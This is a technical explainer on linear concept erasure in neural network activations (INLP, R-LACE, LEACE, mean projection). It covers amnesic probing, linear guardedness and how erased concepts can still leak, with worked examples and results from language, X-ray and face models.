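# Do linear erasure methods fully remove a concept from a neural network's activations, and what follows for causal claims when they do not?

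## How does erasing a concept test whether a network uses it, and how can the test fail?

Concept erasure techniques delete one kind of information from the numbers a neural network computes. Engineers use them for fairness, for example to keep a classifier that screens job applicants from relying on gender. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use them to test whether a network relies on a piece of information. If it does, removing that information should make the network worse at its task. If performance doesn't change, the network presumably wasn't using the information.

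The experiment's reliability depends on how well the concept is deleted. The usual methods are linear, which roughly means that they remove the parts of the network's internal vectors that lie along certain directions. Common examples in this literature are iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020), relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE, 2022) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE, 2023). None of them is guaranteed to remove every trace of a concept, and any of them can also remove other information.

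Each layer of a network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, an activation has 768 numbers. A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on). Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats the model and the probe as separate functions. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output and produces activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ on the way; the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a label. A linear probe scores each label by a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can combine them in more complicated ways.

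### Encoded is not the same as used

If a probe predicts part of speech well, the activations carry information about part of speech, but the rest of the network may not use it. Belinkov points out that researchers train the network $f$ and the probe $g$ separately, and that training $g$ on $f$'s activations doesn't involve the task $f$ was trained for.

A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on data filtered so that every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. A probe could still tell past from present in these models about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. That was within about two points of its accuracy on models trained on the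 same amount of unfiltered data. Part of the explanation is that the models started from pretrained word vectors, which already carried tense. With random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%, still above chance.

Idle information turns up at the very end of language models too. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at trials on which a model picked the wrong answer, and reports that a linear probe on the final layer could still pick out the right one with an accuracy of 0.739. The mismatch also seems to run the other way. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found final-layer activations from which a probe reads the count well, although swapping them for activations from another image no longer affects the answer. Swapping certain middle-layer activations did flip the answer, even though probes recovered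 little about the count there. (Those may carry some intermediate signal and not the count itself, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.)

### The amnesic test

In 2021 Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to answer the question of use by intervening. Call the concept $Z$. The procedure goes like this:

1. Cut the network at some layer. Everything up to the cut is the encoder $h$, everything after it is the classifier $c$, and the output is $\hat{y} = c(h(x))$.
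2. Check that a probe can predict $Z$ from $h(x)$. If it cannot beat guessing, there is nothing to erase and the test does not apply.
3. Fit an erasure on activations with known labels and apply it, which gives an altered activation $h(x)^{\neg Z}$.
4. Feed the altered activation to $c$, whose weights stay exactly as they were.
5. Compare the new behaviour with the old. For a language model this can be the accuracy of its word predictions, or the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the whole distribution over possible words has moved.

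In the paper's example, BERT computes an activation for the word "ran", the erasure removes the information that it is a verb, and the word-prediction layer makes its prediction from what remains.

The test only checks whether $c$, the part of the network after the cut, uses the concept. A network might use a concept in its early layers but no longer use it after the point where the researcher erases it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may be why erasing phrase boundaries late in BERT did not hurt its performance.

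### Projection, rank and nullspace

All the difficulty is in step 3, which takes a little geometry to explain. If each activation had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of paper, with nouns towards the right and verbs towards the left. A linear probe that separates nouns from verbs is then an arrow $w$ from the origin. The probe scores a point by how far it lies along the arrow, and classifies it as a noun if the score is positive. The points that score exactly zero form a line through the origin at right angles to the arrow, called the probe's nullspace.

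To erase, slide each point parallel to the arrow until it lands on the line. If $w$ has length one, the formula is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

This is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest point on the line. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), who introduced INLP in *Null It Out*, therefore claim that the projection is the least harmful linear way to disable a given probe.

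The projection has reduced the sheet to a line, so its rank, the number of independent directions in which the vectors still vary, has dropped from two to one. In a 768-dimensional layer, one such projection leaves 767 directions. A probe for a dozen parts of speech has a dozen weight vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $W$. The nullspace of $W$ consists of every vector $x$ with $Wx = 0$, and projecting onto it removes up to a dozen directions at once.

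Disabling one probe often leaves part of the concept in other directions. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing.

### Two inferences and their premises

Elazar and colleagues interpret a fall in performance as a sign that the network uses $Z$, and little or no change as a sign that $Z$ contributes little. Each interpretation relies on an assumption that the comparison in step 5 does not establish.

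- Behaviour got worse when the researcher erased $Z$. The erasure spared everything else that $c$ depends on. So $c$ was using $Z$.
- Behaviour stayed the same when the researcher erased $Z$. The erasure left nothing of $Z$ that $c$ could use. So $c$ was not using $Z$.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) require two properties of any such intervention. Selectivity is how little the erasure changes other concepts, and completeness is how thoroughly it removes the target concept. (An older, unrelated use of "selectivity" refers to how much better a probe does on real labels than on nonsense labels.) If performance drops after erasure, the conclusion that the network uses the concept depends on selectivity. If performance doesn't drop, the conclusion that the network doesn't use the concept depends on completeness.

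If erasure is not selective, meaning that it removes more than the target concept, we can't tell whether a drop in performance came from losing the concept or from other damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) makes this point about amnesic probing in general. Careful versions of the test therefore also remove random directions for comparison and check whether giving back the concept's true labels restores performance.

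Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that erasure must also be complete for a drop in performance to show that the network needs the concept. Suppose an activation holds a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the erasure sets the first copy to zero. If the later layers read the first copy, performance collapses, even though the layer still holds $y$ in full. Jiang takes this to show only that the network is fragile to one coordinate, not that it needs $y$.

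That objection seems too strict for the toy case. If the coordinate carries only $y$, and the network fails without it, then the network was using $y$ in any ordinary sense. The objection is stronger for a real network, because no one knows what else the deleted direction carried. If $y$ is still fully readable after the erasure, the loss of $y$ doesn't obviously explain the damage, and the network may have failed because it lost something else.

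### Leaky and destructive erasure

If the activation for "ran" marks it as a verb in two places, the erasure might delete one mark while the word-prediction layer uses the other. Predictions would stay accurate, and the researcher would report that part of speech does not matter for predicting words. The report would be wrong, because the layer still used the mark that the erasure missed.

Suppose now that the activations encode part of speech along only one direction, but the direction the probe finds also partly encodes something else, such as the topic of the text. Erasing the probe's direction is then destructive, because it also removes some information about the topic. Predictions get worse, and the researcher reports that the network uses part of speech, although the later layers may have depended only on topic.

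Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, analyse a case where the concept and the main task occupy separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates are enough to predict it perfectly. They prove that a probe trained to maximise the margin between the two classes will still put some weight on the main-task coordinates if these separate the classes among the examples nearest the boundary, because doing so widens the margin. They conclude that performance can fall after amnesic probing erases the probe's direction, even if the network never used the concept.

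They illustrate it in two dimensions with gender and profession. The same picture works for part of speech and topic, and a few numbers show how bad it can get. Let the first number of an activation be 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second 0.5 for texts about sport and −0.5 for texts about finance. Suppose the probe settles on the tilted arrow $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. It classifies all four kinds of word correctly, so nothing looks amiss. Projecting it out gives this:

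| Word | Before | After | Part of speech, from the sign of the first number | Topic, from the sign of the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, sport | (1, 0.5) | (0.12, −0.16) | noun (right) | finance (wrong) |
| Noun, finance | (1, −0.5) | (0.6, −0.8) | noun (right) | finance (right) |
| Verb, sport | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.8) | verb (right) | sport (right) |
| Verb, finance | (−1, −0.5) | (−0.12, 0.16) | verb (right) | sport (wrong) |

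Suppose we run the amnesic test on two networks. The first predicts from part of speech alone, using the sign of the first number. It loses no accuracy after the erasure, so we would conclude that it doesn't use part of speech. The second predicts from topic alone, using the sign of the second number. After the erasure it gets half the kinds of word wrong, so we would conclude that it does use part of speech. Both conclusions are backwards, because the projection failed to remove part of speech and damaged the information about topic.

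Another round of projection would stop the leak, but it would erase the topic too. The four points now lie on a single line, so removing that direction sends them all to (0, 0). A layer with hundreds of dimensions loses much less in each round, but Kumar and colleagues show that each further projection generally shrinks the activations, and that enough of them can destroy everything in the layer.

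### Fixed probes and refit probes

A new probe trained on the erased points in the table separates nouns from verbs without error. The original probe gives every erased point a score of exactly zero, so checking the erasure with that probe alone would make it look perfect.

The researcher trains a fixed probe on the original activations and applies it unchanged after the erasure. This measures how much of the concept a component fitted to the original activations can still detect. A refit probe is trained from scratch on the erased activations, so it measures how much of the concept a component could recover after adapting to the erasure.

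There is a case for using either a fixed probe or a refit one. The layers after the erasure are like a fixed probe, since they keep the weights they learned before it. Canby and colleagues stress that the question is whether a model already uses a property, not whether someone could fine-tune it to do so. A refit probe that recovers the concept therefore does not prove that the later layers still get it. But a fixed probe is a poor stand-in for those layers, because the direction it learned need not match the directions they read. In the table, the fixed probe can no longer detect the concept, while a network that reads the first number is unaffected.

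A probe refit after erasure is therefore the safer check on whether the erasure was complete, but it is mostly useful as a warning. If the probe recovers the concept, unchanged performance no longer shows that the network did without the concept, though it may have. If the probe fails, this rules out recovery only by probes of the same type, so a nonlinear probe might still recover the concept after a linear one fails.

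Jiang ran this check on small networks that track a running state, for example whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. After the probe's single direction was projected out, refit probes scored about the same as before (0.987 before and 0.988 after in one network, 1.000 both times in another). On the parity task and a related task with permutations, erasing that direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, from which most people would conclude that the networks don't use the concept. Jiang then removed all the directions that INLP found, on average between 66 and 100 of the layer's 128. In nine of ten combinations of network and task, the networks lost between 78 and 98% of their accuracy above chance, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by under 4%. This overturned the earlier conclusion, even though the erasure was still incomplete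 because many of the INLP runs hit their limit before the probe reached chance.

That result also matters for other findings that a concept is "readable but unused". In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth and the distance between brackets, but removing the directions the probes found made almost no difference. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 0.967. This is solid evidence that the networks depend on that link, but the evidence that they don't use depth and distance is weaker, because it holds only if the removal was complete. Sharma and colleagues also report that interventions inside the attention mechanism suggest the same directions help determine where attention goes, which is hard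 to reconcile with calling them unused.

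## What does it mean to remove a concept linearly, and what does that guarantee leave out?

If a probe retrained after an erasure fails, that rules out only probes trained the same way. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) identifies a condition on the activations, called linear guardedness, that covers every linear probe, as long as we score the probes in a particular way. The condition is exact and easy to check, but it rules out a good deal less than "no linear probe can find the concept" suggests.

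### The definition

Write $X$ for the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $Z$ for the concept's label. With $k$ classes, $Z$ is a list of $k$ entries, all zero except for a 1 that marks the true class. A linear predictor turns an activation into one score per class,

$$\eta(x) = b + Wx,$$

and a loss function $\mathcal{L}(\eta, z)$ puts a number on how bad those scores are when the true class is $z$. The definition only considers convex losses. A loss is convex if the average of two predictions never costs more than the average of their two losses. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, is convex, and so are squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

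The benchmark is a predictor that ignores the activation and outputs the same scores $b$ every time. The lowest expected loss it can reach is

$$L_\tau = \inf_b \, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b, Z)].$$

Under cross-entropy loss, the best constant predictor outputs the base rates. If 30% of words are nouns, it gives every word a 30% probability of being a noun. Activations linearly guard a concept if, for every nonnegative convex loss, no linear predictor has an expected loss below $L_\tau$, the lowest expected loss possible for a constant predictor.

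The general idea comes from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), which considers only cross-entropy loss and allows an improvement of up to $\varepsilon$ over the constant predictor. Belrose and colleagues allow no improvement under any convex loss. Their definition covers all possible weights, so it applies to both fixed and refit linear readers.

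### Equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The activations linearly guard the concept.
- For every convex loss, a constant prediction is optimal among linear predictors.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with every entry of the label.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class.

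To see why equal means are enough, suppose every class has mean $\mu$, and take any linear predictor. Jensen's inequality extends the definition of convexity from two points to any average, so the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is its prediction at the average activation, $b + W\mu$. That vector is the same for every class, so a constant predictor could have output it:

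$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b + W\mu, Z)] \;\ge\; L_\tau.$$

The proof in the other direction needs only cross-entropy. Start from the best constant predictor, which has $W = 0$ and gives class $i$ its base rate $p_i$. If we now change the weights for class $i$ slightly, the loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}[(p_i - Z_i)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_i) = p_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i]\big).$$

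If this isn't zero, a small step lowers the loss, so the constant predictor can be optimal only if every class mean equals the overall mean. The same equation shows why equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance. It also means that if no linear predictor beats the base rates on cross-entropy, none beats a constant on any other convex loss, such as squared error or hinge loss.

### What an eraser has to do

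An affine eraser multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, $r(x) = Px + b$. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the cross-covariance matrix, whose columns are the covariances of the activation with each entry of the label. The constant doesn't affect covariance, so after the edit the cross-covariance is $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, and the edited activations linearly guard the concept exactly when

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0.$$

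In words, $P$ must send every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero.

In the earlier example of nouns and verbs in texts about sport and finance, the noun mean is $(1, 0)$ and the verb mean is $(-1, 0)$, so the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ lie along the first axis. Projecting out the tilted probe direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ sends the noun mean to $(0.36, -0.48)$ and the verb mean to $(-0.36, 0.48)$. The means still differ, so the erasure has failed, and one matrix multiplication is enough to show this. Projecting out $(1, 0)$ instead sends both means to the origin and leaves the topic information unchanged.

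With $k$ classes, the differences between class means span at most $k - 1$ directions, so the eraser never has to remove more than that. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, they removed 17 of the 768 dimensions. The condition determines what $P$ must delete but not what it does with the rest, so many erasers satisfy it, including mean projection. Of these, LEACE changes the activations least in mean square.

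### Accuracy is not a convex loss

The theorem is about loss, but people who train probes usually report accuracy. Accuracy counts a very confident mistake the same as a narrow one, so it is non-convex and the Jensen argument doesn't apply to it.

Suppose an activation is a single number. In class A, it is $+1$ with probability 0.9 and $-9$ with probability 0.1. In class B, it is $-1$ with probability 0.9 and $+9$ with probability 0.1. Both classes have mean zero, so the activations linearly guard the class. But guessing A for positive numbers and B for negative ones is still right 90% of the time.

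Logistic regression can't find this rule. With a weight of 1, it gives a class-A point at $+1$ a 73% probability of being A, modestly better than 50%. But it gives a class-A point at $-9$ a probability of about 0.01%, which adds a large loss. The average cross-entropy is 1.18, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. The optimal probe therefore predicts 50% for every point, and a researcher who refits it sees chance performance. A unit in the next layer that switches on at zero could still use the threshold.

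Accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100% as the outliers become rarer and more distant. It can't reach 100%, because a threshold that separated the classes perfectly would have their means on opposite sides, and erasure makes those means equal. How accurate a threshold can be in a real layer depends on how lopsided the layer's activations are, which the theorem does not restrict.

Ravfogel and colleagues also noticed the mismatch between loss and accuracy. Their example is a classifier that always gives the right label a probability of $\frac{1}{2} + \Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.01$, its accuracy is perfect, but its cross-entropy is 0.67, barely below 0.69. This shows that one classifier's loss can be a poor guide to its accuracy, but it doesn't quite show that nearly guarded activations can permit perfect accuracy. If a linear classifier is always right, multiplying its weights by a large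 number moves its probabilities for the right labels towards 1, so its loss falls towards zero. The example needs something, such as a penalty on large weights, to prevent that.

To fix this, they give a separate definition based on accuracy, which requires that no linear classifier beat always guessing the most common label by more than $\varepsilon$. They prove that when this holds and the concept splits the data in half, any binary linear classifier trained on the erased activations for another task gives each answer at rates that differ between the concept's two classes by at most $2\varepsilon$.

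Ranking measures have the same problem. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. In the example with outliers, using the number itself as the score gives an AUROC of 0.81. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still be informative about rank when the means are equal. They add that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on the same data as the eraser outputs a constant, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction and gives no information about the erasure.

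### Equal means, unequal spread

Suppose an activation is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability for nouns, and $-3$ or $+3$ with equal probability for verbs. Both classes have mean zero. The squared activation is 1 for every noun and 9 for every verb, so a quadratic probe, which can use squares and products of the inputs, classifies every word correctly.

With two numbers per activation, the classes can differ even when each number on its own has the same mean and variance in both classes. For example, nouns could be at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and verbs at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The product of the two numbers is then $+1$ for nouns and $-1$ for verbs.

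Ravfogel and colleagues use a layout like this, with one cluster in each quadrant, to show how little nonlinearity it takes to recover the concept. A softmax classifier computes a linear score for each of several labels and converts the scores to probabilities. With four labels, one per quadrant, and weights for each label equal to three times the matching corner, the classifier gives the point $(1, 1)$ a probability of 99.5% for its own quadrant. A second linear classifier can then recover the concept by adding the probabilities of the two noun quadrants. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that the stacked classifiers are not a linear setup. They are right, but the layers that follow an erasure in a real network aren't linear either.

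An eraser can also target differences in spread between classes. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, combine LEACE with a projection that removes two directions in which the covariances of the two classes differ most, then repeatedly edit the activations against a nonlinear probe. Matching means and variances isn't enough, because a nonlinear function can still separate the classes. For example, if nouns sit at $+2$ with probability 1/3 and at $-1$ with probability 2/3, and verbs sit at $-2$ with probability 1/3 and at $+1$ with probability 2/3, both classes have mean 0 and variance 2, but $x^3 - 2x$ is positive for every noun and negative for every verb.

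Only full statistical independence between the activations and the concept would prevent every probe from predicting it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can achieve this without damaging the activations, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could encrypt the concept so that no probe could feasibly detect it and no eraser could feasibly remove it. They stop at linear erasure because networks often seem to store features along linear directions, so a linear eraser may remove most of the information about the concept that the network uses. This is an empirical assumption about networks, which the theorem neither supports nor contradicts.

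### Means that cancel across subgroups

The class means can be equal overall and still differ within every subgroup. Suppose that nouns sit at $+0.5$ and verbs at $-0.5$ in texts about sport, and the reverse in texts about finance. If all four kinds of word are equally common, the gaps of $+1$ in sport and $-1$ in finance cancel, and the activations linearly guard part of speech. But anyone who knows the topic can still read part of speech perfectly with a linear rule.

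If the topic is a second number in the activation, this is the four-quadrant layout again, and a nonlinear probe could read part of speech without being told the topic. Once the topic is known, a linear probe is enough.

He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, meaning whatever the activations reveal about a concept beyond what the task label already reveals. They study privacy, where a hospital might share activations computed from medical images for one authorised diagnosis and want to hide something else. Their main result is that the cancelling isn't just bad luck. Let the task label $T$ and the concept $Z$ both be yes-or-no, and let $q$ be the share of inputs with $T = 1$. For task class $t$, let $\mu_t$ be the mean activation, $\rho_t$ the share of inputs that have the concept, and $c_t$ the covariance of activation and concept inside that class. Then

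$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Linear guardedness sets the left side to zero. If the task and the concept are associated, $\rho_1 - \rho_0$ is nonzero, and if the erased activations still carry a linear signal for the task, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is nonzero too. The terms in $c_0$ and $c_1$ must then cancel the last term, so at least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ is nonzero. An erasure that equalises the means overall but keeps a linear signal for an associated task must therefore leave the concept linearly readable within at least one task class.

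The offset can be large. Suppose the task classes are equally common, 90% of one and 10% of the other have the concept, and the mean activations of the two classes differ by 1 along some direction. The last term is then 0.2 along that direction. It cancels only if, within the task classes, inputs with and without the concept differ on average by about 2.2 in the opposite direction, which is more than twice the gap between the task classes.

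A stronger eraser doesn't help either. He and colleagues prove a matching result for erasers that make the activations fully independent of a concept associated with the task. If the erased activations keep any information about the task, someone who knows the task label can always learn something about the concept from them. This can happen even when the concept and the task are not associated. Suppose the task label $T$ and the concept $Z$ are two fair coin flips, and the activation records only whether they match. The activation alone carries no information about $Z$, but together with $T$ it determines $Z$ exactly.

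This matters for amnesic probing because researchers tend to erase concepts that are related to the task. Part of speech, for example, is associated with which word comes next, which is why researchers suspect that language models use it.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After erasure, a linear probe refit on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. But the erased activations still contained information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network given both the activations and the diagnosis predicted tube status with an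 AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A network given only the erased activations scored 0.804 across all patients, but that score alone doesn't establish the problem, because the diagnosis by itself gives 0.886.

The score of 0.771 reflects several kinds of leakage, because the probe was nonlinear and the eraser had not been fitted on these patients. A logistic probe reached only 0.606. To isolate conditional leakage, He and colleagues refitted LEACE on the same activations that would be released, so that its guarantee held exactly for them. The logistic probe still scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. A variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. This suggests that conditional leakage does have a linear part here, but it is small, and most of the 0.771 comes from other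 sources. Some of these results rest on little evidence, since each test set held only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

Equalising the means overall also made collapsed lung harder to detect with a linear probe. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with ordinary LEACE, but only to 0.865 with the variant. As the equation implies, the variant must give up overall guardedness to achieve this.

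He and colleagues found the same pattern in face photographs from CelebA, a public collection, when they tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in four image models. For one of the models, CLIP, a logistic probe given the task attribute scored 0.579 on average at ranking the erased attribute. It scored 0.619 on the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations.

### New data

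The condition $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ holds for the covariances in the sample used to fit the eraser. The true covariances on new inputs differ a little from these estimates.

Suppose the true difference between two class means is $(2, 0)$, but the estimate from a sample is $(2, 0.1)$. The eraser removes the estimated direction, which is slightly tilted from the true one. This leaves a part of the true difference with a length of about 0.1, the size of the sampling error. With hundreds of dimensions, there are hundreds of such errors, and their combined effect leaves more of the true difference behind.

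He and colleagues work out roughly how much. They first rescale the activations so that the spread within each class is about 1 in every direction. With $n$ fitting examples, a share $p$ of which have the concept, the squared length of the leftover difference is then about

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

The leftover grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. It doesn't depend on the concept's original strength, as long as that was large compared with the sampling error. For a layer of 768 numbers, 10,000 examples and an even split, each coordinate is off by about 0.02, and together they leave a gap of 0.55. If the classes are bell-shaped, a linear score exactly along that gap would have an AUROC of 0.65 on new data. With a million examples, it would be 0.52. A rare concept is much harder to erase, because $n\,p(1-p)$ is then close to the number of examples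 that have it. If only 1% of 10,000 examples have the concept, the AUROC would be 0.98.

He and colleagues offer these figures only as a rough upper reference, because a probe has to find the leftover direction from its own data. Ravfogel and colleagues had left precise finite-sample bounds as an open problem, and this argument doesn't supply them, but it fits the face experiments quite well. Each eraser there was fitted on roughly 93,000 images, which gives a reference value of about 0.56 for an attribute present in a fifth of them. On new faces, linear probes without the task label averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, compared with exactly 0.5 on the fitting data.

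In the chest X-rays, a rare class made erasure less accurate. The variant that equalises means within each diagnosis had only about 100 images with a tube from patients without a collapsed lung. When the variant was fitted on some patients and applied to others, a logistic probe still scored 0.651 in that group. The probe scored 0.502 when He and colleagues fitted the variant on the released activations themselves, so nearly all of the leak was estimation error.

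For language models, the sample is usually easier to enlarge. Belrose and colleagues fitted their erasers on about 4 million tokens per model. For a common part of speech and a layer of 768 numbers, the formula gives a leak less than 0.01 above chance. But neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 4 million.

Estimation error probably matters less for the amnesic test than for a refit probe. The leftover difference points in an essentially random direction that depends on the fitting sample. Refitting a probe can find that direction, but the later layers keep their old weights, and there is no reason to expect those weights to pick it up. In the 10,000-example case, the leftover difference along any one direction fixed in advance is typically only about 0.02. A linear probe that scores slightly above chance on new data is therefore weak evidence that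 the network could still read the concept.

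## How do INLP, R-LACE and LEACE choose what to remove, and how much can a linear probe still recover?

An eraser linearly guards a concept if it deletes every difference between the class means. Mean projection, spectral attribute removal (SAL) and LEACE compute those differences from labelled activations and delete them in one step. INLP and R-LACE, which predate the proof that this is enough, train classifiers to choose what to delete. As a result, INLP often deletes far more directions than necessary and still leaves some of the concept behind.

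### INLP

INLP repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects the probe's directions out of the activations. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, or after a fixed number of rounds.

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe in round $i$ has a single weight vector $w_i$. If $P_i$ is the projection so far, starting from $P_1 = I$, the next one is

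$$P_{i+1} = P_i\left(I - \frac{w_i w_i^\top}{w_i^\top w_i}\right).$$

Each new weight vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds remove $n$ directions. With $k$ classes, one round can remove up to $k$ directions.

The stopping rule depends only on the accuracy of the probe the researcher trained, so a badly trained probe can end the loop too early. The loop can also reach its limit on rounds while new probes still predict the concept, as happened in many of Jiang's runs.

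Ravfogel and colleagues also noticed that gender might be undetectable across a set of biographies as a whole but still detectable among those of nurses. So when they use INLP to make a classifier fairer, they train each round's probe on examples from one randomly chosen profession. This is an early attempt to prevent the leakage within subgroups that He and colleagues later analysed.

### R-LACE

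INLP removes whatever direction the current probe uses, without checking whether removing a different direction would hurt the next probe more. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the most harmful direction by setting up a game between a linear predictor and a projection:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big).$$

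Here $x_n$ is an activation, $y_n$ its label and $\ell$ a loss such as cross-entropy. Training adjusts the predictor's weights $\theta$ to minimize the loss and the projection $P$ to maximize it. $P$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}_k$, the set of orthogonal projections that remove $k$ directions. The researcher sets $k$ in advance, ideally to the smallest value at which the loss can reach its maximum.

For squared error, the game has an exact solution. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the activations and a vector $y$ holds the labels, both with their averages subtracted, the best projection removes the single direction $X^\top y$, which is the covariance between activations and label. Cross-entropy has no such formula, so the projection has to be found by gradient steps. A small step away from a valid projection usually leaves the set $\mathcal{P}_k$, because the average of two projections need not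 be a projection. For example, if one projection deletes the horizontal direction in a plane and another deletes the vertical one, their average halves both coordinates and deletes neither.

R-LACE gets around this by allowing partial removal during the search. Write $P = I - Q$, where $Q$ is the part to remove. For a true projection, every eigenvalue of $Q$ is 0 (keep this direction) or 1 (delete it), and $k$ of them are 1. The relaxed version allows anything in between:

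$$\mathcal{F}_k = \{\,Q \text{ symmetric},\ \text{all eigenvalues between 0 and 1},\ \mathrm{tr}(Q) = k\,\}.$$

This set is called the Fantope, and it contains exactly the averages of true rank-$k$ projections. (The paper writes the condition $\mathrm{tr} = k$ for $P$ itself, but it fits the removed part.) The algorithm then alternates between three steps:

1. Hold the projection fixed and take a gradient step on $\theta$ that lowers the loss.
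2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and take a gradient step on the projection that raises the loss.
3. Return to the nearest point of the Fantope. To do this, subtract the same number $\gamma$ from every eigenvalue and clip the results to between 0 and 1, with $\gamma$ chosen so that they add up to $k$.

At the end, the algorithm completely deletes the $k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues and restores the others. In one run with $k = 6$, six eigenvalues were already close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so this step changed little.

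Ravfogel and colleagues say that the relaxation makes the game convex for one player and concave for the other, which usually makes a game easier to solve. That seems wrong, because for fixed $\theta$, cross-entropy is a convex function of $P$, so maximising it over $P$ is not a concave problem. Partial removal also gives weak protection, because if a direction is shrunk to a tenth of its length, a predictor can compensate with a weight ten times as large.

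R-LACE's loss did not settle smoothly in experiments, which "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" attributes to the alternating updates. Every 1,000 batches in the word-vector experiments, the search froze the projection and trained a new predictor to convergence, then kept the projection that gave the highest loss. R-LACE's success in practice owes a good deal to this check, which fits a new probe during the search.

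### Mean projection and SAL

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, propose a much simpler method. For a yes-or-no concept, mean projection takes the difference between the two class means, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and projects it out:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot \delta}{\delta \cdot \delta}\,\delta.$$

The means then coincide, so one projection guards the concept. With $k$ classes, $k - 1$ differences are enough.

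Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from Shao, Ziser and Cohen, projects out the leading left singular vectors of the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$, the directions that covary most with the label. Belrose and colleagues show that SAL guards the concept if it removes as many of these vectors as the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. If it removes fewer, some of the difference between the class means can survive. For a yes-or-no concept there is only one such vector, and SAL is the same as mean projection.

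A few extreme activations can pull a mean far from most of its class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose a version that replaces the mean with the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that any line or plane through it leaves as many points as possible on both sides. They prove that after this projection, every linear classifier makes some minimum number of mistakes, which limits accuracy in a way the theorem about linear guardedness does not.

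But this guarantee is weak in high dimensions. In a layer of 768 numbers, it guarantees only that about one in 769 members of the smaller class will be misclassified. They also show that for some arrangements of points, no single projection can do much better. Because finding the Tukey median takes so much computation in high dimensions, they recommend mean projection in practice.

### LEACE

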